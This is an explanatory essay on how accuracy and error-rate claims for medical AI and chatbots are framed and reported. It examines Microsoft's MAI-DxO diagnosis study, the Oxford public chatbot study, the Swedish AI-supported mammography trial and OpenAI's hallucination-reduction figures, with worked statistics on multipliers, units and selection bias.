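In their abstract, Nori and colleagues give both accuracy rates and the type of doctor, putting the AI at 80%, "four times higher than the 20% average of generalist physicians". The 20% cost saving they report next comes from the same setting as the 80%. They mention the ban on references only later, in the methods and the limitations.

King and Nori paired the figures differently in their post. They open with the higher score, "up to 85%", and call the generalists "experienced physicians". The next sentence discusses cost-effectiveness without indicating that a different setting produced the saving. The doctors' 20% score and the study's limits appear further down.

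News coverage mostly followed the post. Mikhail (2025), in *Microsoft claims its AI tool can diagnose complex medical cases*, puts "four times more accurately than doctors" in her *Fortune* headline and gives the limits near the end. She also writes that Microsoft trained the system using the US medical licensing exam, which King and Nori had mentioned only as a test that earlier AI systems took. Knobloch, in *On the way to medical superintelligence*, leaves the difficulty of the cases out of his summary line and writes that the AI diagnoses "patients" four times more accurately and more cheaply. McKay, in *Microsoft's MAI-DxO Crushes Doctors at Medical Diagnosis while Cutting Costs*, lists the 85.5% directly above the cost saving.

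Some reporters covered the same material more carefully. The Decoder's *Microsoft's MAI-DxO boosts AI diagnostic accuracy and cuts costs* pairs 79.9% accuracy with a cost of $2,397, both from the same setting. The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* mentions the ban in brackets right after the doctors' score. Shryock (2025), in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms physicians on complex diagnostic challenges*, told readers of a trade magazine for doctors that the AI had beaten people answering "with limited resources". Each of these details took only a few words, so lack of space doesn't explain why other reports left them out.

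### The larger study of 2026

Microsoft published a new version of the study in the journal *Science* on 22 October 2026 and announced it in Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). This time some of the doctors could use textbooks and search the internet, and the researchers added a second set of cases from US emergency departments. The Korean journalist 박 (2026), in *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, reports the main figures:

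| Cases and comparator | MAI-DxO | Doctors | Multiplier | Absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journal cases, doctors without references | 83% | 22% | 3.8 | 61 points |
| Journal cases, doctors with textbooks and web search | 83% | 36% | 2.3 | 47 points |
| Emergency cases | 80% | 47% | 1.7 | 33 points |

(Microsoft's own figure for the first row is 3.7, presumably from unrounded scores.)

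The AI's score hardly changes between the rows. The multiplier falls by more than half because the doctors do better, first when they have reference material and then when the cases are less unusual. The 2025 headline figure came from a test that banned references. Lifting the ban raised the doctors' score by 14 points, or nearly two-thirds, and cut the multiplier from about four to a little over two.

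Even when doctors could look things up, the AI led by 33 points on emergency cases, which would be a very large gap in any hospital. The Ukrainian journalist Сизов (2026), drawing on TechCrunch's reporting, adds in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* that the comparison again left out specialists and teams of doctors, who normally handle such cases. He also notes that much of the improvement comes from stronger underlying models, and that MAI-DxO did best with OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The physician Yesil (2026), in *Microsoft Diagnostic AI Beats Generalists On Hard Cases*, likewise thinks the models "still do the heavy lifting".

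A buyer who wants to know what an orchestrator adds can copy the design of *GraphDx* (2026), a paper on a rival system. *GraphDx* tests three language models, each with plain instructions, with MAI-DxO's method and with the paper's own method. The simulated patient and the judge stay the same throughout, so any difference among a single model's scores comes from the method.

The press now had several correct multipliers available. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) gives "more than twice as accurate as general physicians", the figure for doctors with references, as does Revell's *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (2026). The Indian news site ummid.com used *Microsoft claims new AI diagnosis tool up to 4 times more accurate* (2026) as its headline. The subheading of 박's article applies the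 3.7 multiplier to both rare diseases and emergencies, although the article later gives 1.7 for emergencies.

None of these figures comes from treating patients. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that the simulation did not establish patient outcomes. Microsoft is working with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, a Boston hospital, on a study with real patients in emergency and hospital care, which would produce the system's first field result.

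Other researchers have also begun testing AI on ordinary hospital cases. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes a study, also in *Science*, that included emergency patients from Beth Israel. Researchers graded an OpenAI reasoning model's diagnoses at three points between arrival and admission, and it matched and often outperformed doctors. This supports Microsoft's broader claim better than the journal cases do, because nobody chose these patients for being puzzling cases. *Diagnosing Before the Answer* (2026) builds a test much like Microsoft's from records of real emergency visits for chest pain, with evidence released on request at a fixed price. It reports a *dangerous-miss rate* beside accuracy and cost. A hospital would want that rate separately, because sending home someone with a heart attack is far worse than mistaking one harmless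 cause of chest pain for another.

### Doctors with an AI assistant

Hospitals are more likely to give an AI system to their doctors than to replace the doctors with it. The gain in accuracy then depends on how often the doctors are wrong, how often the AI is right in those cases, and whether the doctors believe it.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, measured how an AI assistant changed the accuracy of 46 doctors in dermatology from 21 countries. Each doctor answered 16 multiple-choice questions about skin conditions, first alone and then after seeing the answer of the assistant, CORA, which searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites what it finds. The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, so they were 1.17 times as accurate with CORA and made 40% fewer errors.

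Of the 736 answers, 110 changed from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong, a net gain of 87 correct answers. The paper's counts also imply that CORA alone was right about 87.5% of the time. Doctors with CORA therefore did better than doctors alone but worse than CORA alone. A vendor who quoted CORA's own score would have overstated the doctors' gain by about five points.

Citations explain part of both the shortfall and the gain. When CORA was right and the doctor had been wrong, doctors switched to its answer 77% of the time if they thought a citation supported it and 34% of the time if they did not. Trust in citations also misled doctors when CORA was wrong. Those who had started with the right answer gave it up in 15 of 23 cases where a citation seemed to support CORA's mistake, but in only 2 of 25 where none did. These numbers are small, but the difference is too large to attribute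 to chance. A hospital that buys an assistant because it cites its sources should check whether those sources support its answers.

Studies of this kind can repeat the problem with Microsoft's first comparator. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, 42 orthopaedic doctors diagnosed 40 rare diseases, then saw an AI model's suggestions and answered again. The researchers did not let them consult references between the two rounds. This isolates the effect of the AI's suggestions, but it compares an AI assistant with no help, and most doctors already have a search engine. In Microsoft's 2026 study, reference material alone raised doctors' accuracy from 22% to 36%, so some of the apparent benefit of an AI assistant in such an experiment may come from information the doctors could have looked up.

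## Medical AI tested with real users: a chatbot study and a breast-screening trial

The dermatology doctors who used CORA were less accurate than CORA alone, even though they had medical training and the questions were multiple-choice. A member of the public who asks a chatbot about symptoms has to decide what to tell it and how much of its answer to believe. Researchers at the University of Oxford measured how much accuracy is lost when people use a model this way, and found a much larger loss than the doctors had with CORA.

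### The Oxford chatbot study

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 adults in the UK written medical scenarios and asked them to respond as if they were the patient at home. Each scenario described the patient's symptoms, lifestyle and medical history, including details unrelated to the illness. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions that had led them to choose it.

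Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios and revised them until they all agreed on the right course of action. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions worth considering. A participant's answer counted as correct if it included anything on their combined list.

The researchers assigned the participants at random to four groups. Three groups used a chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+. The control group could use anything they would normally use at home, and most used a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service (NHS) website. Each group produced 600 answers.

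When the models received the full text of a scenario, they named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, a significant difference. If the chatbot users succeeded in a third of cases, the control group succeeded in about 47%.

A company could divide 95% by 47% and announce that its chatbot is twice as accurate as people with a search engine. But people who used the chatbot were about 0.7 times as accurate as people with a search engine, giving roughly 140 fewer correct answers per 1,000.

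The models were much weaker at choosing a course of action, which determines whether a seriously ill person gets to hospital. Alone, they chose correctly 56.3% of the time. People using them chose correctly less than 44.2% of the time, which was not significantly different from the control group. All four groups tended to underestimate how serious the situation was.

The scoring may have inflated the models' results. It didn't penalize wrong guesses, so a longer list of conditions was more likely to be marked correct, and participants listed only 1.33 conditions on average. But this can't explain why chatbot users did worse than people with a search engine, because the same rules applied to both groups.

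### Where the information was lost

Bean and colleagues searched the conversations for the conditions the chatbots mentioned, which shows how much accuracy was lost before the participants gave their answers.

| Share of cases with a relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, given the whole scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Mentioned during the conversation | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
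| Named in the person's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

The average drop from the first row to the second was about 26 points, mostly because the chatbots had less information. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the opening message left out part of what the chatbot needed. In seven of those 16, the person mentioned more symptoms later. Some people asked only narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited what the chatbot could usefully reply.

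A further 34 points or more were lost between the chatbot mentioning a relevant condition and the person giving a final answer. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. People's final answers were correct for 38.7% of the conditions they listed, so people were only slightly better at picking from the suggestions than someone choosing at random.

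The chatbots also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed on the brain in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, but the other was told to lie down in a dark room. Another chatbot advised someone in the UK to call part of an American phone number and, in the same conversation, the Australian emergency number.

Nobody in the study was ill, so participants had no pain to describe and less reason to press for a clear answer. They also read their symptoms from a page, which may have made the task easier for them than for a frightened patient. The models date from 2024, and stronger ones have since replaced them. Bean and colleagues doubt that better benchmark scores will necessarily help real users, since the models already had most of the medical knowledge the scenarios required.

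### Newer chatbots

Doctors ask patients questions rather than relying on them to volunteer the right facts. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a 1975 study of 80 new outpatients in which doctors' diagnoses based on the referral letter and the patient's history matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases. A chatbot that interviews its user might recover some of the accuracy that the Oxford participants lost.

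*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), a Google study, randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users with real symptoms to one of five chatbots built on Google's Gemini models. One answered whatever the user asked, as most consumer chatbots do. The other four were designed to get more information before giving a diagnosis, using either the standard questions taught to medical students or questions they chose themselves. The researchers then checked whether the chatbot's list of five possible conditions included the diagnosis the person had received from a clinician.

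The four interviewing chatbots averaged about 75% accuracy, which Breda and colleagues describe as "27.57% higher accuracy" than the ordinary chatbot. If that is a relative improvement, the ordinary chatbot scored about 59%, and if it means percentage points, about 47%. Either would be a large gain from a change of instructions, but a buyer would need to know which it was.

The chatbots also did better than clinicians who read the same conversations and wrote their own lists of diagnoses. The reported odds ratio of 2.56 comes from a test that counts only the cases where just one of the two lists contained the right diagnosis. The AI's list was the right one in about 72% of those cases, which does not mean that the AI was 2.56 times as accurate overall. The clinicians could not question the patients, so the result compares skill at reading transcripts, which is only part of a doctor's work.

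The Google study addresses only the loss at the start of the conversation, because it scored the chatbot's list of diagnoses. The Oxford study scored what people took away from the conversation, where the larger loss occurred. A Fitbit user could have received a list of five diagnoses that included the right one and believed another. The accuracy figures also cover only the 1,228 people, about 9% of the total, who reported a clinician's diagnosis, although they closely resembled the rest in age, sex and type of illness.

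*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy et al., 2026) reports a test, without real users, of the health service that OpenAI launched in January 2026. The researchers wrote 60 cases, varied each in 16 ways and collected 960 responses. The service recognised classic emergencies such as strokes, but in 52% of all emergencies it recommended less urgent care than the patient needed. In borderline cases, its advice shifted markedly, mostly towards less urgent care, when a relative or friend played down the symptoms.

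The format of such a test also affects the result. Researchers reran part of the test on five other models, using both exam-style questions with four fixed answers and messages worded as a patient would write them. The models chose the right level of urgency 6.4 percentage points more often with the patient-style messages, so a test without users can underrate a chatbot as well as overrate it.

None of this repeats the Oxford experiment with a 2026 model and a control group, so it remains unclear whether people using today's chatbots would do better than people using a search engine. There is also little evidence on what people do with chatbot advice. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a research review, reports that studies of chatbot diagnosis have mostly asked people what they intend to do and seldom observed what they did.

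### What benchmark scores predict

Bean and colleagues checked whether tests without human participants would have predicted their result. They gave the three models 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark of medical licensing exam questions. The models' scores were largely unrelated to how well people did when using them. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions about a condition while the people using it scored below 20%.

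The researchers also replaced the participants with a language model instructed to play a patient with no medical knowledge. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of conversations, far more often than the real people did. Their results also did not predict which scenarios people would do well in. A company that tests its chatbot on simulated patients could therefore misjudge both how well real people will do overall and which scenarios they will find difficult.

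Benchmarks can also differ from practice in their case mix. Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues (2026), in *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation*, sorted 18,707 consumer health questions from six public benchmarks by subject and purpose. The researchers, who work at Apple, compared the mix with the reasons Americans visit a doctor's office:

| Purpose | Benchmark questions | Visits to doctors' offices |
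|---|---|---|
| Managing a long-term illness | 5.5% | 39% |
| Preventive care | 2.7% | 23% |
| New symptoms | 24.2% | 24% |

Suppose a chatbot answers 60% of questions about long-term illness correctly and 90% of all others. It would score 88% on a benchmark with the mix in the middle column, and 78% if long-term illness made up 39% of the questions, as it does of visits. Rajkomar and colleagues show only that the benchmarks would hardly reveal such a weakness, not that real chatbots have it. The mix of visits is also an imperfect guide, because people probably ask chatbots many things they would never see a doctor about.

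Tests on real patient records come closer to practice, but the choice of measure still matters. In *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025) had an OpenAI model look for medication problems in the records of 277 patients in north-west England, and an experienced clinician checked its output. The model flagged every patient who had a problem (100% sensitivity), but it identified all the problems and proposed the right solution for only 46.9% of patients. Most of its errors came from failing to account for the patient's circumstances or how the health service works. Errors of medical fact were much rarer.

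The model also flagged about 17% of the patients who had no problem. If 100 of a surgery's 1,000 patients had a problem, it would flag all 100 and about 150 of the other 900. The researchers had deliberately chosen many complicated patients, so both the 46.9% and the 17% could be different in an ordinary surgery.

A model that helps the public little may still help clinicians. In a Nairobi trial summarised by Normand and colleagues, Korom and colleagues built GPT-4o, one of the three models in the Oxford study, into the record system of 15 clinics. Over 39,849 visits, clinicians who had the AI made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than colleagues without it. A 16% cut would prevent 16 misdiagnoses per 1,000 patients if clinicians misdiagnose 10% of patients, and about three if they misdiagnose 2%. Patients' reports of their own outcomes did not differ significantly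 between the two groups.

### The Swedish breast-screening trial

Sweden regularly invites women aged 40 to 74 to have a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. Two radiologists normally read each set of images, and they call a woman back for further tests if they see something suspicious. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that compared this routine with one in which AI software decided how many radiologists would read each set.

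The software, Transpara, gave each woman's images a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the images that scored 9 or lower, and two read those that scored 10. Radiologists saw the risk score from the start. For the higher scores, the software also marked suspicious areas, but the radiologists were told to read the images before turning the marks on. They made the final decision for every woman. Among the 1.2% of examinations that the software rated as extremely high risk, they recalled only 39%.

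The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of the two routines. It excluded no one eligible for screening, and only 172 women opted out. Sixteen radiologists read the images, and before each session they rolled a die to decide which group's images they would read. The same radiologists therefore worked with and without the AI, so it is unlikely that the AI group had better radiologists.

Most of the results appeared in 2025. The trial's main measure had to wait for two years of follow-up, because it was the number of *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a clear mammogram and before the next one. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, reported it in *The Lancet*. The table combines the results of both papers, with rates per 1,000 women in brackets:

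| | With AI | Two radiologists | Ratio | Difference per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4) | 262 (5.0) | 1.29 | 1.4 more |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55) | 93 (1.76) | 0.88 | 0.2 fewer |
| All known cancers | 420 (7.9) | 355 (6.7) | 1.18 | 1.2 more |
| Healthy women recalled | 772 (14.6) | 765 (14.5) | 1.01 | 0.1 more |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 (1,155) | 109,692 (2,075) | 0.56 | 920 fewer |

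Sensitivity, the first row divided by the third, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. It was therefore 1.09 times as high with AI, and the difference of 6.7 percentage points was statistically significant. This ratio comes from ordinary patients and the doctors who look after them, unlike Microsoft's claim of four times doctors' accuracy.

### The 12% and the quarter

The same figures can also support a more striking multiplier. Interval cancers fell by 12%, from 93 to 82, in groups of nearly equal size. The share of cancers that screening missed fell by about a quarter, from 26.2% to 19.5%, which could easily be misreported as "a quarter fewer missed cancers".

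The two figures differ because the AI group had 65 more known cancers in total, so the same number of missed cancers is a smaller share. If both groups had had 355 known cancers and the AI routine had still left 82 interval cancers, its sensitivity would have been 76.9%, about 3 points above the two radiologists'. So about half of the 6.7-point gain comes from extra cancers that had no counterpart among the control women within two years. Some of these were probably found early, with counterparts in the control group that the next screening will detect.

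The 12% reduction could easily be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval, the range of ratios reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 0.65 to 1.18, or from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The researchers designed the trial to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and it narrowly did so. Hall (2026), in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact in Reducing*, quotes them as writing that the study was "not powered to show superiority".

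The announcements were less careful. *The Lancet*'s press release, which ecancer published as *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), opens by presenting the 12% as a plain reduction. ScreenPoint Medical, which makes the software, put "12% reduction in interval cancer rate" in the title of its *MASAI RCT*, though the text below calls the reduction "noninferior", the statistical term for not meaningfully worse. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the 12% with the two counts, 82 and 93, so a reader can see that the gap is 11 women out of more than 100,000.

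The rise in sensitivity was also reported in two ways. ecancer gives the relative improvement, a 9% increase. ScreenPoint Medical, the vendor, describes sensitivity as "6.7% higher", which understates its own product's improvement because 6.7 is the absolute difference in percentage points.

Still, the 12% reduction in interval cancers may be a good part of what better reading could achieve. ecancer cites estimates that radiologists could have spotted 20% to 30% of interval cancers on the earlier mammogram, while the rest were not yet visible. On those estimates, perfect reading would have prevented about 19 to 28 of the control group's 93 interval cancers. The AI group had 11 fewer, which is about 40% to 60% of the preventable cases if the difference is real.

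### Two radiologists or one

A Swedish screening service can use these results almost directly, because the trial compared screening with AI to the routine the service already uses. Cancer was as rare among the women in the trial as it is in Swedish screening, so the precision figures apply too. Of the women recalled, 30.5% had cancer when radiologists used AI and 25.5% when they did not.

In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each mammogram. The AI routine took 1.15 readings per woman, so an American clinic that copied it would do about 15% more reading, while a Swedish clinic does 44% less. The American clinic could keep a single reading and use only the AI's scores and marks, but the trial did not test that. One radiologist tends to find fewer cancers than two, so the AI routine could improve detection more in the United States than in Sweden. The trial had no single-reader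 group, so it could not measure how much more.

The number of false alarms may not carry over either. The Swedish radiologists recalled only about 2% of women, which Hernström and colleagues call low by international standards. They mention a Spanish study in which radiologists working in pairs recalled more than 6%. The Spanish radiologists found 5.7 cancers per 1,000 women without AI and later found 8.1 with it, a ratio of 1.42, but they saved no reading work and the comparison was not randomised. In studies from Sweden and Hungary that used AI differently, detection rose by only 4% to 5%. Detection ratios for software with the same general purpose have therefore ranged from 1.04 to 1.42, depending on the product and how the radiologists used it.

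### What the 44% counts

The 44% cut in work refers to the number of readings. An interim report on the first 80,000 women had found a cut of the same size. MedImaging, a trade news site, noted at the time that the researchers had not measured the time saved. The researchers estimated that if a radiologist reads 50 mammograms an hour, the AI routine would save one radiologist 4.6 months of work on the 40,000 women in the AI group.

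At that speed, a service that screens 50,000 women a year would save about 920 hours, or nearly six months of one radiologist's time. The true figure is probably lower. The AI removed second readings of images it had scored as less risky, which radiologists presumably read faster than average. The AI group also had 83 more women to recall for further tests, work that a count of readings leaves out.

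A hospital has to pay for the software and for treating the additional cancers, though treating them early may cost less than treating them later. Hernström and colleagues wrote in 2025 that cost-effectiveness analyses were under way. Where radiologists are scarce, saving 920 hours may be worthwhile even if the service saves no money.

### Deaths and harmless cancers

This trial cannot show whether AI-supported screening saves lives. Most women who develop breast cancer do not die of it within two years, so measuring an effect on deaths would take many more years of follow-up and probably more women. Interval cancers serve as a substitute for deaths because they tend to be more aggressive than the cancers that screening finds.

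Screening can also do harm through overdiagnosis, which means finding cancers that would never have made the woman ill and so leading to unnecessary surgery or radiotherapy. Screening found 53 more invasive cancers in the AI group than in the control group, and 33 of these were of the lowest grade, which usually grow slowly. But the AI group also had 16 triple-negative cancers, a particularly aggressive type, compared with 6 in the control group. The AI group had no more low-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts, a common source of overdiagnosis, than the control group.

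The results come from one country, one make of mammography machine, one AI product and mostly experienced radiologists. These limits matter least in Sweden, where many regions have begun to introduce the method, according to Lund University. The women's next screening should help settle whether the AI routine led to overdiagnosis. If the AI found cancers early, fewer should be found in the AI group at that screening than in the control group, provided both groups are screened the same way. If the numbers are equal, some of the 76 additional women diagnosed through the AI routine would probably have been better off without the diagnosis.

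## Claims that AI makes fewer factual errors

The Swedish researchers published the number of women and cancers in each group, so anyone can recalculate their ratios. Companies that sell chatbots often announce only the ratio. In May 2026 OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's default model, GPT-5.3 Instant, with GPT-5.5 Instant. OpenAI wrote in *GPT-5.5 Instant* (2026) that the new model produced "52.5% fewer hallucinated claims" than the old one on difficult questions in areas like medicine, law and finance. A *hallucination* is a false statement that a language model presents as fact. OpenAI also reported that inaccurate claims fell by 37.3% in conversations that users had flagged for factual errors.

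The post gives neither the old rate nor the new one, so the gain could be large or trivial, as with Anthropic's claim of 60% fewer false positives. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) repeated both percentages and the type of question, also without rates. MindStudio's *GPT-5.5 Instant Cuts Hallucination Rates by 50%+*, a software vendor's blog post, gave rates of about 20% before and about 3% after, which would be a cut of 85%.

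### The rates behind the claims

OpenAI claimed several times between August 2025 and May 2026 that its models make fewer factual errors. In the table, "answers" means the share of answers that contain an error, and "claims" means the share of individual statements that are false. Thinking models reason at length before they reply, and Instant models reply quickly.

| Model and comparator | Announced cut in errors | Old and new rate | Prompts |
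|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 against GPT-4o | about 45% (answers) | 20.6%, 11.6% | Typical ChatGPT use |
| GPT-5 thinking against o3 | about 80% (answers) | 22.0%, 4.8% | Typical ChatGPT use |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking against GPT-5.1 Thinking | 30% (answers) | 8.8%, 6.1% | ChatGPT queries |
| GPT-5.3 Instant against "prior models" | 26.8% (unit unclear) | Not given | High-stakes |
| GPT-5.4 against GPT-5.2 | 33% (claims), 18% (answers) | Not given | User-flagged |
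| GPT-5.5 against GPT-5.4 | 23% (claims), 3% (answers) | In a chart only | User-flagged |
| GPT-5.5 Instant against GPT-5.3 Instant | 52.5% (claims) | In a chart only | High-stakes |
| GPT-5.5 Instant against GPT-5.3 Instant | 37.3% (claims) | In a chart only | User-flagged |

The GPT-5 claims are the best documented. TechInformed's *OpenAI launches GPT-5* quotes the company's statement that, with web search on, the model's answers were about 45% less likely than GPT-4o's to contain a factual error. The rates in OpenAI's chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* work out to 90 fewer answers per 1,000 with a major false claim for GPT-5 than for GPT-4o, and 172 fewer for GPT-5 thinking than for o3. The announcement left out the word "major". OpenAI also claimed "six times fewer" hallucinations on open-ended questions, and its chart *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing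 Enabled)* supports this too. On three question sets, o3 made false claims 4.5% to 5.7% of the time, and GPT-5 thinking 0.7% to 1.0%.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* (2025) gives the rates in its appendix. With web search, the share of answers without errors rose from 91.2% to 93.9%, so answers with errors fell by 27 per 1,000, or about 30%. Without search, the share rose only from 87.3% to 88.0%, so answers with errors fell by seven per 1,000, or under 6%. A bank that blocks its staff's chatbot from the internet should expect a reduction closer to 6% than 30%. OpenAI also ran the models at their maximum reasoning effort, which many users won't do.

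On the same day, OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) called the new model "on par with (or slightly better)" than its predecessors on factual accuracy. (A system card is the document of test results that a developer publishes with a model.) Both descriptions are defensible for a change of 27 in 1,000. The choice of predecessor also made the headline reduction larger, if the small news site AIgazine read the system card's charts correctly. Its article *GPT-5.2 Slashes Hallucinations by 40%* reported that 7.3% of answers from the original GPT-5 had a major error, compared with 8.8% for GPT-5.1 and 5.8% for GPT-5.2. Measured against GPT-5, the cut would be 21%. Slashdot's *GPT-5.2 Arrives as OpenAI Scrambles To Respond To Gemini 3's Gains* reported the reduction as 38%, which matches neither pair of rates in OpenAI's post.

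OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant* (2026) gives less detail than earlier announcements, reporting four percentage reductions in hallucinations but no hallucination rates. On high-stakes questions, hallucinations fell by 26.8% with web access and 19.7% without it. On user-flagged conversations, they fell by 22.5% with web access and 9.6% without it. VentureBeat put the largest figure in its headline, *GPT-5.3 Instant cuts hallucinations by 26.8%*. The model's system card has no section on hallucinations.

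### Claims, answers and conversations

Halving the share of false claims does not halve the share of answers that contain one. Suppose an answer makes n factual claims, and each is false with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that the answer contains at least one false claim is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With 20 claims per answer, cutting p from 4% to 2% lowers the share of answers with an error from 56% to 33%. That is a reduction of 40%, and a third of the answers are still wrong somewhere. The gap between the two reductions widens as the starting rate rises:

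| Share of claims that are false | Share of 20-claim answers with an error | Reduction in such answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1% to 0.5% | 18.2% to 9.5% | 48% |
| 4% to 2% | 55.8% to 33.2% | 40% |
| 20% to 10% | 98.8% to 87.8% | 11% |

In a conversation with five such answers, the same cut from 4% to 2% lowers the chance of at least one error only from 98% to 87%.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* shows this effect. It reports that claims were 33% less likely to be false, but whole answers were only 18% less likely to contain an error. The formula gives these two figures if answers have 20 claims and 8% of the old model's claims were false, though other combinations would also fit.

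The gap was much wider for the next model, GPT-5.5. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that the model's claims are "23% more likely to be factually correct", but that its answers contain an error only 3% less often. OpenAI attributes the difference to GPT-5.5 making more claims per answer. If GPT-5.4 made 20 claims per answer and 5.3% were false, about 25 claims per answer from GPT-5.5 would be enough to erase most of the improvement per answer.

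The 23% figure is also oddly worded. No model can be correct more than 100% of the time, so if "23% more likely to be correct" is literally true, at most 81% of GPT-5.4's claims were correct. That is possible in a set of conversations chosen because earlier models had failed in them. But OpenAI may have meant that claims were 23% less likely to be false, the measure it used in its GPT-5.4 announcement. If 10% of claims were false before, a 23% reduction would leave 7.7% false, whereas a 23% increase in correct claims would be impossible.

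Errors also cluster in the same answers more than the formula assumes. In the GPT-5 chart, GPT-4o averaged 6.8 correct claims per answer and 12.9% of its claims were false, so an average answer had nearly eight claims, about one of them false. If errors were independent, about two-thirds of its answers would contain at least one. The figure in the chart is 20.6%, partly because it counts only major errors and probably also because some answers contain several errors.

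In the same chart, GPT-5 without extended thinking averaged 5.9 correct claims per answer, 13% fewer than GPT-4o. It made fewer false statements partly because it made fewer statements overall. Many readers would welcome a shorter answer with fewer errors, but a researcher collecting facts might not.

Journalists mix up the units as well. *GPT-5 Is Here*, a newsletter post from The Algorithmic Bridge, describes GPT-5's hallucination rate as "26% smaller" than GPT-4o's and gives the rates in brackets as 11.6% and 20.6%. But 11.6% is 44% lower than 20.6%. The 26% figure is the drop in the share of individual claims that were false, from 12.9% to 9.6%. The mistake here made GPT-5 look worse than it was.

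The right unit for an error rate depends on how the buyer uses the text. A lawyer who takes a single citation from an answer needs the rate per claim, while a clinic that sends patients whole answers needs the rate per answer.

### Tests built from old mistakes

The 37.3% reduction comes from conversations that users of earlier models had flagged as containing factual errors. A test like this can favour the new model. If two equally good models each get 10% of 1,000 prompts wrong, independently of each other, the old model gets 100 wrong. A tester who uses only those 100 prompts will find that the new model gets about 10 of them wrong, and can announce 90% fewer errors. The test leaves out the 900 prompts the old model answered correctly, and the new model gets about 90 of those wrong.

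Rerunning the old model removes part of the bias, and OpenAI appears to have done so. *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) states that the figures for older models come from their latest versions and may differ from those published at launch. OpenAI followed the same practice with the later GPT-5.6.

How much it helps to rerun the old model on the prompts it failed depends on why it failed. If its 100 errors were random, it will get only about 10 of those prompts wrong the second time, about as many as the new model. If they all came from fixed misconceptions, it will get all 100 wrong again. If half came from each, it will get about 53 wrong and the new model about 10, so the tester would still report 81% fewer errors for a model that is no better.

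Models from one company probably find many of the same questions hard, which makes the bias smaller than in this example. OpenAI's results also suggest that it is modest. In both Instant releases, the improvement was smaller on flagged conversations than on high-stakes questions, whereas a strong selection effect would tend to produce the reverse. GPT-5.5's answers improved by only 3% on flagged conversations. Some of the flags may also have come from users of models older than the comparator, and those flags would favour the new model less.

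The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes how OpenAI replays old conversations in some of its other safety tests. OpenAI takes real conversations, has the new model write the last reply again, and labels the result automatically. When it later did this with GPT-5.4 itself, the new replies had different problem rates from the model's original ones. A fair comparison therefore has to replay the conversations with both models, because comparing new replies from one with stored replies from the other would mix this difference into the result.

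OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.5 Instant included one set without the selection problem, which it calls the primary set. The prompts in this set are representative of ChatGPT conversations that depend heavily on facts. The release post gives figures for the high-stakes and user-flagged sets but not for the primary set, though OpenAI writes in the system card that the model improved significantly on all three. It adds that none of the error rates reflect how often ordinary users encounter errors. The primary set's figure would be the most useful to a company whose staff ask ChatGPT everyday factual questions.

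### What the grader counts

In these tests, a language model with web access looks for the errors. OpenAI acknowledged in its GPT-5.2 post that such graders make mistakes, which can make the reported reduction too small or too large. Suppose 4% of the old model's claims and 2% of the new model's are false, and the grader finds them all but also wrongly flags 2% of the true claims. It would report error rates of 5.9% and 4.0%, a cut of a third instead of a half. But if the grader makes some of the same factual errors as the new model, it will miss them and make the improvement look too large. A buyer can estimate the grader's reliability by having an expert recheck a few hundred of its verdicts.

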